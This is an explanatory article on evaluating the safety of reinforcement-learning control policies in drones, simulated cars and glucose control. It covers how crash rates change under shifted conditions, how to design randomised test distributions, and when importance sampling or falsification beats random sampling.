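A simpler shield with fixed glucose and insulin thresholds often did worse than no shield at all. It gave large insulin doses when glucose was high, which pushed glucose too low, and then recommended meals that pushed it up again. But with weak policies such as PCPO, it could outperform the predictive shield, which only reweights what the policy proposes and so can help little when the proposals are bad. Kwon and colleagues also warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate the predictive shield's predictions.

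### Two racing drones

A larger change in the physics can produce a far larger gap. Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, trained policies to race two quadcopters, called the 3-inch and 5-inch drones, through a figure-eight course of seven gates. Each episode lasts up to 12 seconds. The simulator records a collision when the drone touches the ground or leaves a box 10 metres wide and 7 metres high.

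For each drone, Ferede and colleagues trained one policy on its exact measured parameters and others with every parameter varied by up to 10%, 20% or 30%. They also trained a general policy on ranges wide enough to cover both drones. Each policy then flew 1,000 simulated runs on each drone. The table leaves out the policies with 10% and 20% variation, which also crashed in every run on the drone they weren't trained for.

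| Training parameters | Crashes, 3-inch drone | Crashes, 5-inch drone | Mean gates passed, 3-inch | Mean gates passed, 5-inch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-inch, exact | 0.6% | 100% | 46 | 2 |
| 3-inch, ±30% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 41 | 4 |
| 5-inch, exact | 100% | 2.0% | 1 | 59 |
| 5-inch, ±30% | 100% | 0.1% | 3 | 49 |
| Wide ranges covering both | 5.4% | 1.2% | 40 | 52 |

Varying the parameters by 30% during training made the specialised policies slightly safer on their own drone but barely helped them on the other. Ferede and colleagues attribute this to the two drones' parameter ranges not overlapping. For example, the thrust coefficient is 14.3 for the 3-inch drone and 27.1 for the 5-inch one. Varying 14.3 by 30% gives values from 10.0 to 18.6, so the 3-inch policy never trained with anything close to the larger drone's thrust. The two drones also respond very differently to pitch commands.

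The general policy, a single small network, flew both drones in simulation and on the real machines. It was slower than the specialised policies, and on the 3-inch drone its crash rate was 5.4%, while every specialised policy stayed below 1%, so a developer who needs only one drone would have reason to prefer a specialised policy.

### More scenarios and different drivers

With large driving datasets, researchers can measure how the crash rate changes as training contexts are added, which they cannot do with two drones. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars by self-play, in which copies of one policy drive every vehicle in the scene. Each training scenario takes its road layout, starting positions and destinations from a nine-second recording of real traffic. They trained policies on 10, 100,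 1,000, 10,000 or 50,000 scenarios and tested them on scenarios kept out of training. A collision counts as at fault if the other vehicle is in front and the policy's car is moving towards it, which excludes cases in which another car hits the policy's car from behind.

For policies that used no human driving data, the at-fault collision rate fell from 14% with 10 training scenarios to between 0.5% and 1% with 50,000. When the other vehicles replayed recorded human driving, the share of episodes with any collision fell from 25.2% to 2%. These rates were measured on new scenarios, and calculating the evaluation gap would also require the rates on the training scenarios. Those rates cannot be negative, so the gap is no larger than the rate on new scenarios. With 50,000 training scenarios, the gap in at-fault collisions is therefore at most about one percentage point.

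Cornelisse and colleagues also picked the 200 test scenarios in which the recorded path of the policy's car crossed the paths of others most often. The policies drove each scenario ten times among replayed human traffic. Some policies were also penalised during training for straying from a model of human driving, which was fitted to only 30 minutes of recordings.

| Training scenarios | At-fault collisions, no human data | At-fault collisions, 30 minutes of human data |
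|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% |

Most of the improvement came before 10,000 scenarios. The small rise after that is weak evidence of harm, because the standard errors of about half a point were calculated as if ten drives through one scenario were ten different scenarios. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest that difficult interactions are sparse in the recordings, so the policy rarely practises them. More recordings of the same kind may do little to change that.

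A driving policy also has to cope with how other people drive, and self-play exposes it to only a narrow range of driving behaviour. On ordinary test scenarios, the policy trained without human data had an at-fault rate of 2.1% among replayed human drivers, 1.5 percentage points higher than among copies of itself. With 30 minutes of human data, the difference was about 0.2 points.

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, found a similar weakness in 1,000 scenarios chosen for their busy interactions. Their self-play policies had almost no at-fault collisions when a similar self-play policy drove the other cars. When a simple rule-based model drove them, the rate was about ten times as high and showed no steady improvement over 100 billion steps of training. The rule-based cars keep to their lane and adjust their speed to the vehicle ahead, and Distelzweig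 and colleagues describe them as predictable and cooperative. The policies had apparently learned to rely on how the other cars drove in training, which more self-play could not correct.

### Moving to another city

Two studies from 2026 reached different conclusions about whether driving skill learned in one city carries over to another. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) moved policies from Boston to Singapore, where people drive on the left. Their starting policy, which imitated human drivers in Boston, reached its destination in only 42% of tests in Singapore. Self-play on maps of Singapore raised this to between 87% and 94%, depending on which stage of training they selected. The same kind of self-play in Boston helped far less, and they call the benefits of self-play "largely city-specific".

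Their results show that a tester who recorded only collisions would have missed most of the imitation policy's failures in Singapore. The policy failed in 57.7% of episodes: it left the road in 36.0% and collided with another vehicle in 3.9%, and most of the remaining failures were timeouts.

In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) found almost no drop in performance when the city changed. They trained five self-play policies, each on a different set of maps: Waymo's recordings, the multi-city nuPlan dataset, nuPlan's American cities, Las Vegas alone, and five synthetic towns. During training, the simulator randomised the traffic, the vehicles' dynamics and sizes, and the weights in the reward. It also added hazards such as construction zones, crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians.

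Wu and colleagues scored each policy's safety from 0 to 1 in five places, using the lowest of four component scores: avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the road, driving in the right direction and keeping enough time to avoid a collision. Averaged over the five places, the policies scored between 0.722 and 0.740, and none did consistently better on the maps it had trained on. The policy trained on synthetic towns scored lowest, but only 0.018 below the best. Singapore had one of the highest average scores, 0.833, although four of the five policies had trained only on maps with right-hand traffic. Every policy scored lowest in Las Vegas, including the one trained there, and the average was 0.544.

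This is good evidence against a large home advantage under heavy randomisation, but it cannot exclude a small one. Each combination of policy and place had only about 100 scenarios, so its average could have a standard error of up to 0.05. The test could easily miss a rise in collisions from 1% to 3% in a new city. The other vehicles also replayed recordings, so they could not respond to the policy's car.

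The two results are compatible because the policies were trained very differently. Wang and colleagues trained their Boston policy in recorded scenarios, with a penalty for departing from an imitation of Boston drivers. The *TerraZero* policies were trained without imitation, in traffic that was randomly generated even when the maps came from one city. Wu and colleagues credit the randomisation for the successful transfer, which is plausible, but their comparison varied the maps and kept the randomisation, so it does not isolate the effect of randomisation. Training a policy on the same maps without randomisation would test their explanation directly.

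### What governs the size of the gap

Las Vegas illustrates a difficulty in interpreting any of these gaps. The policy trained there was less safe at home than in Singapore, because Las Vegas was a harder test. Let $\pi_A$ be a policy trained on contexts $A$ and $\pi_B$ one trained in the same way on contexts $B$. The gap when $\pi_A$ moves from $A$ to $B$ is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{CR}(\pi_A,B)-\mathrm{CR}(\pi_A,A)
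&=\big[\mathrm{CR}(\pi_B,B)-\mathrm{CR}(\pi_A,A)\big] && \text{difference in difficulty}\\
&\quad+\big[\mathrm{CR}(\pi_A,B)-\mathrm{CR}(\pi_B,B)\big] && \text{cost of training elsewhere}
\end{aligned}
$$

In Ferede and colleagues' experiments, the policy trained on the exact 3-inch drone parameters crashed in 0.6% of runs on the 3-inch drone and 100% on the 5-inch drone, a gap of 99.4 points. The policy trained on the exact 5-inch parameters crashed in 2.0% of runs on the 5-inch drone, so the difference in difficulty accounts for 1.4 points of the gap and training on the wrong drone for 98.0. In *TerraZero*, the differences between cities came almost entirely from difficulty. The diabetes study had no policies trained on the test patients, so its 10-point drop cannot be divided this way.

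How much safety an agent loses in a new environment depends first on whether its training covered similar conditions. The loss was almost total for drones trained and tested on separate parameter ranges, but small for cars trained in heavily randomised traffic. As in MetaDrive, training on more contexts reduced crashes on new roads, but only along the dimension that varied. An agent trained on thousands of road layouts, or for billions of extra steps among copies of the same driver, still has not encountered different kinds of drivers. The loss also depends on the task. A racing drone that applies the wrong thrust can hit the ground within a second or two, while a poor insulin dose may leave time for a correction.

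These gaps can't be compared directly because they measure different things. The 10 points in the diabetes study are a share of time, the 99 points for drones are a share of flights lasting up to 12 seconds, and the driving figures are shares of short traffic scenarios. At a constant risk, a collision rate of 1% per nine-second scenario would mean about four collisions per hour of driving. Collisions also differ in severity. In the experiments by Cornelisse and colleagues, 23.3% of at-fault collisions by the policy without human data changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2.0% for a policy with human data. The risk of serious injury rises substantially at that level.

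Which of two gaps is larger can depend on whether they are measured in percentage points or as ratios. With PPO-Lagrangian, time outside the glucose range rose by 10 percentage points on new patients, to 1.7 times its earlier level. The self-play car's at-fault rate rose by only 1.5 percentage points when it drove among replayed human drivers instead of copies of itself, but the rate more than tripled.

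## How is a randomised test environment designed?

The crash rate in a randomised test depends on which contexts the tester chooses to sample. In the drone experiments, the same policy crashed in almost no runs with one set of physical parameters and in every run with another. The tester therefore has to justify several choices, beginning with the conditions in which the policy is supposed to be safe.

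### The operating domain and its factors

Those conditions make up the operating domain, which engineers of automated vehicles call the operational design domain. It covers the conditions in which the designers specifically built the system to operate safely, according to the standard definition quoted in *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (Putze, de Graaff and colleagues, 2026). In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The draft regulations emphasised defining this domain, according to a note by the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

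A description such as "city streets in daylight and light rain" is too general to define a test. In *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, Schäfer and Cichon (2025) describe the step from such labels to concrete test cases as unstructured. They divide the domain into small sections and derive test cases for each, using a shunting locomotive as their example.

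The tester next lists everything that can vary:

- the starting state
- the layout
- the dynamics, such as mass and friction
- sensing
- actuation, meaning how faithfully motors or brakes carry out commands
- delay
- the behaviour of other agents

Anything missing from the list keeps its default value in every episode, so the test provides no evidence about it.

A factor on the list can also hardly matter. In *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026) built a grid world where a hidden wind pushes the agent towards a wall. Once the agent is against the wall, the wind cannot move it further. They measured how much different winds change the next step, and got 0.871 when every interior position counted equally but 0.620 at the positions that a randomly acting agent visited. They warn that widening a factor's range does not reliably make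 it matter more. Their measure covers only single steps, so a tester who cares about crashes should check more directly, by varying one factor alone and seeing whether the crash rate changes.

### Ranges and distributions

The best basis for a range is a set of measurements from the places and machines where the policy will operate. However, a range that runs from the smallest to the largest measurement is usually too narrow. If $n$ measurements and the next value met in deployment come independently from the same continuous distribution, the new value is equally likely to take any rank among all $n+1$. Hence

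$$\Pr(\text{next value falls outside the measured range})=\frac{2}{n+1}.$$

If a factor's range is set by the lowest and highest of 20 measurements, its value in a new context has a 9.5% chance of falling outside that range. With six independent factors, each measured 20 times, at least one will fall outside its range in 45% of new contexts. The tester should therefore widen the ranges or take more measurements, especially before running a policy on real hardware.

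The distribution within each range depends on the purpose of the test. To estimate the crash rate in use, the tester can draw values as often as they occur there. Uniform draws give rare values more episodes, which helps to show where the policy fails, but the average crash rate then does not estimate the rate at a real site unless the tester weights the episodes by how often their values occur there.

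Factors that occur together should be drawn together. If it rains in 30% of episodes, and rain both makes the road slippery and blurs the sensors, the two problems coincide in 30% of episodes. A simulator that draws each problem independently at 30% would combine them in only 9%. A simple remedy is to draw the weather first, then draw friction and sensor quality from ranges that depend on it.

Some links between factors are harder to sample, such as a rule that restricts both the distance between two cars and their relative speed. Putze and colleagues use constraint solvers to find scenarios that obey such rules, and measure the diversity of the resulting set. A diverse set is useful for finding different kinds of failure, but a solver does not normally return scenarios with known probabilities, so the share that end in a crash is not a crash rate for a stated distribution.

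### What changes during an episode

Drawing a value at every step instead of once per episode can remove a hazard from the test. Suppose friction varies from day to day, uniformly between 0.4 and 0.9. With one draw per episode, some episodes take place on a slippery road. If the simulator redraws friction every tenth of a second, a car that brakes for two seconds encounters 20 values. Their average stays close to 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.03, so no episode is slippery.

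A realistic test may need both a constant sensor error, drawn once, and independent noise, drawn at every step. Averaging ten readings reduces independent noise of 0.5 metres to about 0.16 metres, but it does not correct a sensor that always reads 0.5 metres too far.

### Scenarios that no policy could survive

A random generator will sometimes place a van two metres in front of a moving car. A crash is evidence against the policy only if different actions would have avoided it. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore generates each threat together with a response by the vehicle under test, and a successful response shows that the threat was avoidable. The response starts after a reaction delay and can use information about the threatening vehicle only once the threat has begun.

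*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses a simpler rule. It counts a collision as avoidable if, at any instant, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to the side or a clear distance ahead greater than

$$d_{\text{stop}}=\frac{v^2}{2a}+1.5\ \text{metres},\qquad a=6.5\ \text{m/s}^2,$$

where $v$ is the car's speed. At 50 kilometres per hour this distance is 16.3 metres. The paper presents the rule as weak evidence and no substitute for a full analysis of where the car could go. Braking at 6.5 m/s² requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.66, so on a wet road the rule can label an unavoidable crash as avoidable. *SaFeR* (2026) instead learns a function that separates positions of the other vehicle from which the car could still escape from those that make a collision inevitable.

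Labelling hard scenarios is usually better than deleting them. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts scenarios into easy, medium and hard according to how sharply a reference driver would have to brake. The reference driver matters because a scenario can be impossible at one speed and easy at a lower one. Deleting every crash in which the car was going too fast to stop would excuse a policy that speeds.

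### Packer and colleagues' three versions

The 2018 experiments of Packer and colleagues are an early example of a complete design, with two or three physical parameters varied in each of six control tasks. These are their settings for Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot:

| Parameter | Deterministic | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor power | 0.75 | 0.60–0.90 | 0.40–0.60 or 0.90–1.10 |
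| Torso density | 1,000 | 750–1,250 | 500–750 or 1,250–1,500 |
| Joint friction | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | 0.2–0.5 or 1.1–1.4 |

The simulator draws the three parameters independently. In every Extreme episode, all three fall outside their Random ranges, each either above or below, which gives eight possible combinations. Neither version includes a robot with weak motors but ordinary density and friction, so researchers cannot tell from this design which single change a policy fails to handle.

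Packer and colleagues trained policies on each version and tested them on all three, which gives nine pairings. Five of these enter their summary scores:

| Trained on | Tested on Deterministic | Tested on Random | Tested on Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Default | Extrapolation | Extrapolation |
| Random | – | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
| Extreme | – | – | – |

Interpolation means testing on contexts similar to those in training, and extrapolation means testing on different ones. The Extrapolation score is the geometric mean of three success rates. For example, rates of 90%, 40% and 60% give a score of $(0.9\times0.4\times0.6)^{1/3}=60\%$. Success means reaching a goal such as walking 20 metres, so an agent can fail without crashing.

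Most policies trained for 15,000 episodes, and each test ran for 1,000 episodes. The table shows average success over the six tasks for four of the methods. A2C, like PPO, is a standard training algorithm. EPOpt concentrates training on the episodes with the lowest reward, and RL² trains a network with memory to adapt to its current environment.

| Method | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
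|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1% | 76.6% | 63.7% |
| PPO | 78.2% | 70.6% | 48.4% |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4% | 85.2% | 59.3% |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8% | 46.3% | 33.5% |

Policies trained on the Deterministic version usually did much worse on Random and even worse on Extreme. Training on Random contexts produced fairly good results on similar contexts without any special method. EPOpt improved PPO's average but mostly failed to learn with A2C. Plain A2C had the highest Extrapolation score.

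The Default and Interpolation scores belong to different policies, so the difference between them is not an evaluation gap. Scores also differ widely between tasks, which the averages do not show. On Hopper, PPO scored 85.5%, 39.7% and 10.4%. On MountainCar, in which a car has to climb a hill, it scored 100%, 84.1% and 90.2%. Packer and colleagues found that many of MountainCar's Extreme contexts gave the car a strong push, which made the hill easier to climb. A context far from the training range is therefore not necessarily hard.

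*Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) still describes extrapolation as a fundamental challenge, and generalising from only a few contexts as impossible without prior knowledge of how the environment works.

### When the randomised test becomes the nominal one

When a developer trains a policy on a randomised distribution, a test drawn from that distribution is a nominal test. The developer needs a separate, shifted test for evidence about other conditions. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes domain randomisation as the easiest way to make the training dynamics resemble the test dynamics. A good result on the training distribution shows that this has worked for the contexts in that distribution, however wide its ranges are.

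Kirk and colleagues note that testing a policy on held-out scenario seeds from the training distribution checks only that it has not memorised its training levels. They still recommend this test as the minimum standard.

A shifted test can combine familiar values in new ways or use new values. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, training varies friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity fixed at 1, or gravity between 0.5 and 1 with friction fixed at 1. Setting both to 0.5 tests a new combination, while a friction of 0.2 is outside the training range. Kirk and colleagues expect new values to be harder than new combinations, and see no reason why a standard policy should respond correctly to values entirely outside its training range.

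The generator has to let the tester set these factors. Some generators build a whole level from one scenario seed, with no way to request low friction or a narrow road. Kirk and colleagues recommend combining random generation of details with direct control over the factors of interest.

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) used a shifted test to measure safety in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*. They trained simulated robots to reach goals, press buttons, push objects and follow a circle while avoiding hazards. In each training episode, the simulator drew gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction uniformly from 0.3 to 1.7. For testing, it drew them from 0.15 to 0.3 or from 1.7 to 2.5 and added more obstacles. They trained each method with three seeds and ran each policy for 100 test episodes.

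The paper's method estimates the hidden dynamics during the episode and bases a shield on the estimate. In the shifted test, it earned high reward with few violations on every task. Two of the six comparison methods also kept violations low but earned less reward, although all six received the true parameter values as inputs. The dynamics and the number of obstacles changed together, so the test cannot separate their contributions to a method's failures.

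The test intervals are also unequal in width. If values are drawn uniformly across both, 84% come from the upper interval, and all five parameters are low in only about one episode in 10,000. A test of 100 episodes would almost certainly miss that case. Drawing from the lower and upper intervals equally often would raise its frequency to one episode in 32.

A developer may respond to a poor result on a shifted test by adding the test's contexts to the training distribution. That can make the policy safer, but the test then becomes another nominal test, so the developer needs a new shifted test.

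### Choosing the individual contexts

A tester who has fixed the distribution still has to choose which contexts to run. A grid tries every combination of a few values for each factor. With five values per factor, the number of episodes grows as $5^d$:

| Factors ($d$) | Episodes |
|---|---|
| 3 | 125 |
| 6 | 15,625 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 |

A grid that tests every combination of five values for each of ten factors needs about 9.8 million episodes. At ten seconds per episode, these would take one simulator about three years. The grid can also miss a failure that occurs between the tested values.

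Covering arrays reduce the number of tests by covering every combination of values for only a few factors at a time. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) had 16 factors with 31.25 billion possible combinations, but 47 tests were enough to include every pair of values from different factors. Such a set can still miss a failure that requires three particular values together.

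Independent random draws work with any number of factors, and their typical error shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ with the number of episodes $N$. But uniform draws rarely combine several particular extremes. Suppose a car is in danger only when friction, braking force and visibility are all in the worst tenth of their ranges. Independent uniform draws produce this in an average of one in 1,000 episodes ($0.1^3$), so a test of 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no such case. If five factors must all be in their worst tenth, the frequency falls to one in 100,000. If a particular combination matters, the tester should test it separately.

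Random points also leave gaps and clusters. *Exploring multi-dimensional spaces* (Kucherenko, Albrecht and Saltelli, 2015) explains Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each factor's range into $N$ equal intervals, places one value in each, and combines the values of different factors at random. With 100 episodes, friction, like every other factor, takes one value in each hundredth of its range. Combinations can still cluster, because the method spreads out each factor separately.

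Low-discrepancy sequences, such as those of Sobol and Halton, are fixed sequences of points designed to cover combinations of factors evenly too. If two factors each have a low half and a high half, the first four Sobol points in Kucherenko and colleagues' version cover each of the four combinations exactly once. With ten factors, covering every combination of halves exactly once takes $2^{10}$, or 1,024, points.

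In theory, the error of a low-discrepancy sequence of $N$ points eventually shrinks almost as fast as $1/N$, much faster than the $1/\sqrt N$ of random sampling. For ten factors, this faster rate may begin only after about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, points, though the advantage often appears sooner when a few factors matter most. Kucherenko and colleagues found Sobol sequences generally the most accurate on their test functions, while Latin hypercube sampling could do better on some functions with few points. The theory assumes a function of bounded variation. Crash outcomes often violate this assumption because they can jump from 0 to 1 across a slanted boundary in, for example, a plot of speed against friction.

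Spreading tests evenly across the space of possible scenarios does not direct them towards failures. In driving tests, *Life-long Learning and Testing for Automated Vehicles via Adaptive Scenario Sampling* (2024) found that a low-discrepancy method covered the space very well but was slow to find critical scenarios. This is one reason to use adversarial search. *Paracosm* (2019), a tool for testing driving systems, uses Halton sequences by default to avoid leaving large regions untested, and can then search near the failures it finds.

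Independent draws have an advantage for estimating the main crash rate because standard confidence bounds apply to them. The points in a Latin hypercube or Sobol set depend on one another, so the tester needs several separately randomised sets to estimate the error. These two methods are more useful for mapping where a policy fails.

### A test specification for a simulated car

Suppose a developer has trained a delivery car for one-way, single-lane city streets with a speed limit of 30 kilometres per hour. Cars are parked on both sides, so the delivery car cannot swerve. In every episode, a van pulls out ahead and blocks the lane for five seconds. The numbers below are invented, but a real specification would need the same entries. The test draws values uniformly within each range.

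| Factor | Values | Drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Speed of 0–30 km/h | Once |
| Layout | New street map from a scenario seed | Once |
| Weather | Dry in 70% of episodes, wet in 30% | Once |
| Friction | 0.70–0.90 if dry, 0.40–0.60 if wet | Once |
| Light | Night in 25% of dry episodes, otherwise day | Once |
| Sensing | Typical distance error of 0.1–0.3 m on dry days, 0.3–0.6 m otherwise | Typical size once, error at every step |
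| Brakes | 85–100% of the force that tyre grip allows | Once |
| Delay | 0.1–0.3 s between observation and braking | Once |
| Van | Pulls out 10–40 m ahead | Once |

Training used the same distribution but different street maps. A crash is any contact with another vehicle or a kerb. The simulator records a timeout after 90 seconds as a task failure, so a car that never moves does not count as a success.

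To label the scenarios, the developer calculates the distance that a reference driver needs to stop:

$$S=1.5+v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2b\mu g}.$$

Here $v$ is speed, $\tau$ is delay, $b$ is brake strength as a fraction, $\mu$ is friction, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and 1.5 metres is a margin. At the speed limit of 30 kilometres per hour, the worst dry case needs 9.95 metres, so every dry scenario is avoidable. The worst wet case needs 14.4 metres. Averaged over the ranges, the van appears too close for a car driving at the limit to stop with the full margin, even with perfect braking, in about 3.5% of wet episodes, or about 100 of 10,000 episodes overall. At 23 kilometres per hour, the car could stop in time in all of these scenarios, so the developer keeps them and labels them "avoidable only below the speed limit".

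The full specification has five parts:

| Test | Contexts | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | One training street on a dry day, all ranges at their midpoints | 1,000 |
| Matching | The distribution above, with new streets | 10,000 |
| New combination | Wet nights, which never occur in training | 2,000 |
| One factor shifted | Friction of 0.25–0.40, brakes at 70–85%, or a delay of 0.3–0.5 s | 2,000 for each factor |
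| All three shifted | The three changes together | 2,000 |

The tests with a single shift show which change causes trouble, and the last test shows whether the changes are worse together. Shifted scenarios can also be harder for any driver. With friction at 0.25, the weakest ordinary brakes and the longest ordinary delay, the reference driver needs 20.7 metres to stop from the speed limit. The developer should therefore report crashes separately for scenarios in which a driver at the speed limit could have avoided one. Because a van appears in every episode, all these crash rates are per encounter with a van, not per delivery.

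The developer finalises the generator before seeing any results, so that nobody can adjust the ranges to suit the policy. The developer then tests policies from five training seeds on the same scenarios. After the test, the developer publishes the code and its version, the ranges, the scenario seeds, the crash definition and the labelling rule, so that another team can rerun each scenario or draw new ones.

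### Are the ranges arbitrary?

Critics can object that a tester chose the ranges to produce a particular result. This objection is fair if Packer and colleagues' scores are treated as forecasts, because the researchers chose their ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the Deterministic version would struggle on Random and fail on Extreme. Their results show that changes of that size can make these policies fail, but not how often such changes occur in use. The objection also applies to a nominal test, because setting the width of every range to zero is also a choice, and usually a less realistic one.

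Measurements can justify many of the ranges used for randomisation. Where they can't, reporting results separately for each condition makes the choice of range less important. Suppose policy A crashes in 0.5% of dry episodes and 6% of wet ones, while policy B crashes in 1% and 3%. A has the lower overall crash rate if less than about 14% of episodes are wet, and B has the lower rate otherwise. Two testers who disagree about whether 30% or 50% of episodes should be wet would still both prefer B. If they disagree about whether it should be 10% or 20%, they would prefer different policies and need better weather data to decide.

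For conditions that nobody has measured, the tester can lower friction in small steps until the crash rate passes a stated limit, then report the friction at that point. This figure does not depend on the tester's choice of friction range, but it still depends on how the other factors are set.

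## When is it better to search for failures than to sample at random?

Suppose a delivery car meets an icy road once in 1,000 episodes, crashes in half of the icy episodes and never crashes otherwise. Its overall crash rate is 0.05%. A tester who runs 2,000 random episodes can expect two icy ones and one crash, but has a $(1-0.0005)^{2000}$, or about 37%, chance of seeing no crash and missing the danger on ice.

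If $p$ is the true crash rate and $n$ the number of episodes, the typical error of the observed rate, as a share of $p$, is $\sqrt{(1-p)/(np)}$. This relative standard error is about 100% for the icy car. Reducing it to 10% takes about $100/p$ episodes, or 200,000 here. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule in powers of ten: a failure probability near $10^{-r}$ needs about $10^{r+2}$ random samples. For a car that crashes in 5% of episodes, 2,000 random episodes already give about 100 crashes and a relative error of 10%, so a tester gains little from anything more elaborate. Directed testing becomes worthwhile when failures are so rare that the tester cannot run enough random episodes to estimate their rate well.

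### Drawing dangerous contexts more often

The tester can put ice in half of the test episodes and then correct for having done so, which is called importance sampling. Let $q(c)$ be the probability of context $c$ in the distribution that the crash rate should describe, and $r(c)$ its probability in the test, known as the proposal. Then

$$\mathrm{CR}(\pi,q)=\sum_c q(c)\,p_\pi(c)=\sum_c r(c)\,\frac{q(c)}{r(c)}\,p_\pi(c).$$

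So if the tester draws contexts from $r$, counts each crash as $q(c)/r(c)$ of a crash and averages over all episodes, the estimated crash rate is correct on average. If half of the episodes have ice, each crash on ice counts as 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, of a crash. About 500 of 2,000 episodes end in a crash, so the estimated crash rate is 500 × 0.002 / 2,000, or 0.05%.

Each episode now scores 0.002 with probability one quarter and 0 otherwise. The variance of a single score is $0.25\times0.002^2-0.0005^2=7.5\times10^{-7}$, so its standard deviation is 1.73 times the mean. Over 2,000 episodes, the relative standard error is $1.73/\sqrt{2000}$, or 3.9%. Random sampling would need about 1.3 million episodes to match that.

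| Test of 2,000 episodes | Expected icy episodes | Expected crashes | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice at its natural frequency | 2 | 1 | 100% |
| Ice in half of episodes | 1,000 | 500 | 3.9% |
| Ice in every episode | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2.2% |

Putting ice in every episode gives the smallest error only because this car never crashes without ice. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) prove in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that the best proposal draws each context in proportion to $q(c)\sqrt{p_\pi(c)}$. The tester does not know $p_\pi(c)$ in advance, so any proposal used in practice depends on a guess about where the policy fails.

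The weights also depend on the assumed frequency of ice. If ice really occurs twice in 1,000 episodes, the true crash rate is 0.1%, but the test still gives an estimate of 0.05% with an apparent error of 4%.

### When the proposal misses a failure

Suppose low sun dazzles the car's camera in one episode in 500, and the car crashes in half of those episodes too. The true crash rate rises to 0.15%. A tester who suspects only ice draws icy roads half the time and overcast, ice-free roads the other half. No episode contains glare, so the estimate settles at 0.05%, a third of the true rate, however many episodes the tester runs. The weighted average is correct only if $r(c)$ is above zero for every context in which the policy can crash.

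Giving a type of failure a very small probability in the proposal is hardly better than giving it zero. If the proposal includes glare once in 100,000 episodes, each glare crash has a weight of 200. About 99% of tests with 2,000 episodes contain no glare crash and report roughly 0.05%. Almost all the others contain one, which adds 10 percentage points to the estimate. The average over many tests is the correct 0.15%, but no single test comes near it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which studies rare failures of language models, calls this under-coverage and warns that it can occur even when the proposal produces more failures than before. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports that estimates from a common adaptive method become less stable when there are several separate kinds of failure.

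One protection is to draw half the episodes from the original distribution $q$. No weight can then exceed 2, so a single crash cannot dominate the result. But the test is no better than 1,000 ordinary random episodes at finding a failure nobody suspected, and it would still miss the glare crashes 37% of the time.

Yang and colleagues found under-coverage when they tested simulated cars during overtaking. One of their 20-second scenarios takes more than 1,400 numbers to describe, because other drivers can act every tenth of a second. Their proposal distribution leaves most of this behaviour natural and changes it only at critical moments. At those moments, it chooses each manoeuvre in proportion to its natural probability multiplied by the probability that a crash follows. Suppose the car ahead naturally brakes hard in 1% of such moments and a crash follows 10% of the time, while the alternatives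 lead to a crash 0.01% of the time. The proposal would choose hard braking in 91% of these moments, with a weight of 0.011 (1% divided by 91%).

Those crash probabilities are hard to learn because nearly all simulated drives end without a crash. Dense reinforcement learning deletes the uncritical states from each recorded sequence, joins the critical ones and passes the crash signal back along the shortened sequence. Mcity, a vehicle-testing centre at the University of Michigan, describes this as discarding long spans of expected behaviour and keeping dangerous moments, such as another driver running a red light.

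Yang and colleagues decide which states are critical using driver models that stand in for the car under test. When they used a single model that drove more cautiously than the tested car, the proposal distribution omitted dangerous scenarios and the estimate did not converge to the true crash rate. A mixture of three models, one normal, one aggressive and one cautious, corrected this. For a car trained with PPO, reaching the chosen precision took 157 million tests in natural traffic, 5.7 million with an equal mixture of the models, and 3.7 million with a mixture fitted to that car.

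### Looking for a single crash

Importance sampling estimates how often a policy fails, but an engineer who wants to find and repair a fault needs only an example of failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any disturbance that makes the system fail (falsification), finding the most likely such disturbance, and estimating the probability of failure. A single crash disproves the claim that a policy never crashes, but it does not show whether the policy crashes once in ten episodes or once in ten million. If a search finds no failures, the policy may still fail under conditions the search did not cover.

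Falsification usually starts by turning a safety rule into a number that shows how close an episode came to breaking it. Take the survey's example of two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. With horizontal distance $d_h$ and vertical distance $d_v$, the safety margin is

$$\min_t\ \max\big(d_h(t)-500,\ d_v(t)-100\big).$$

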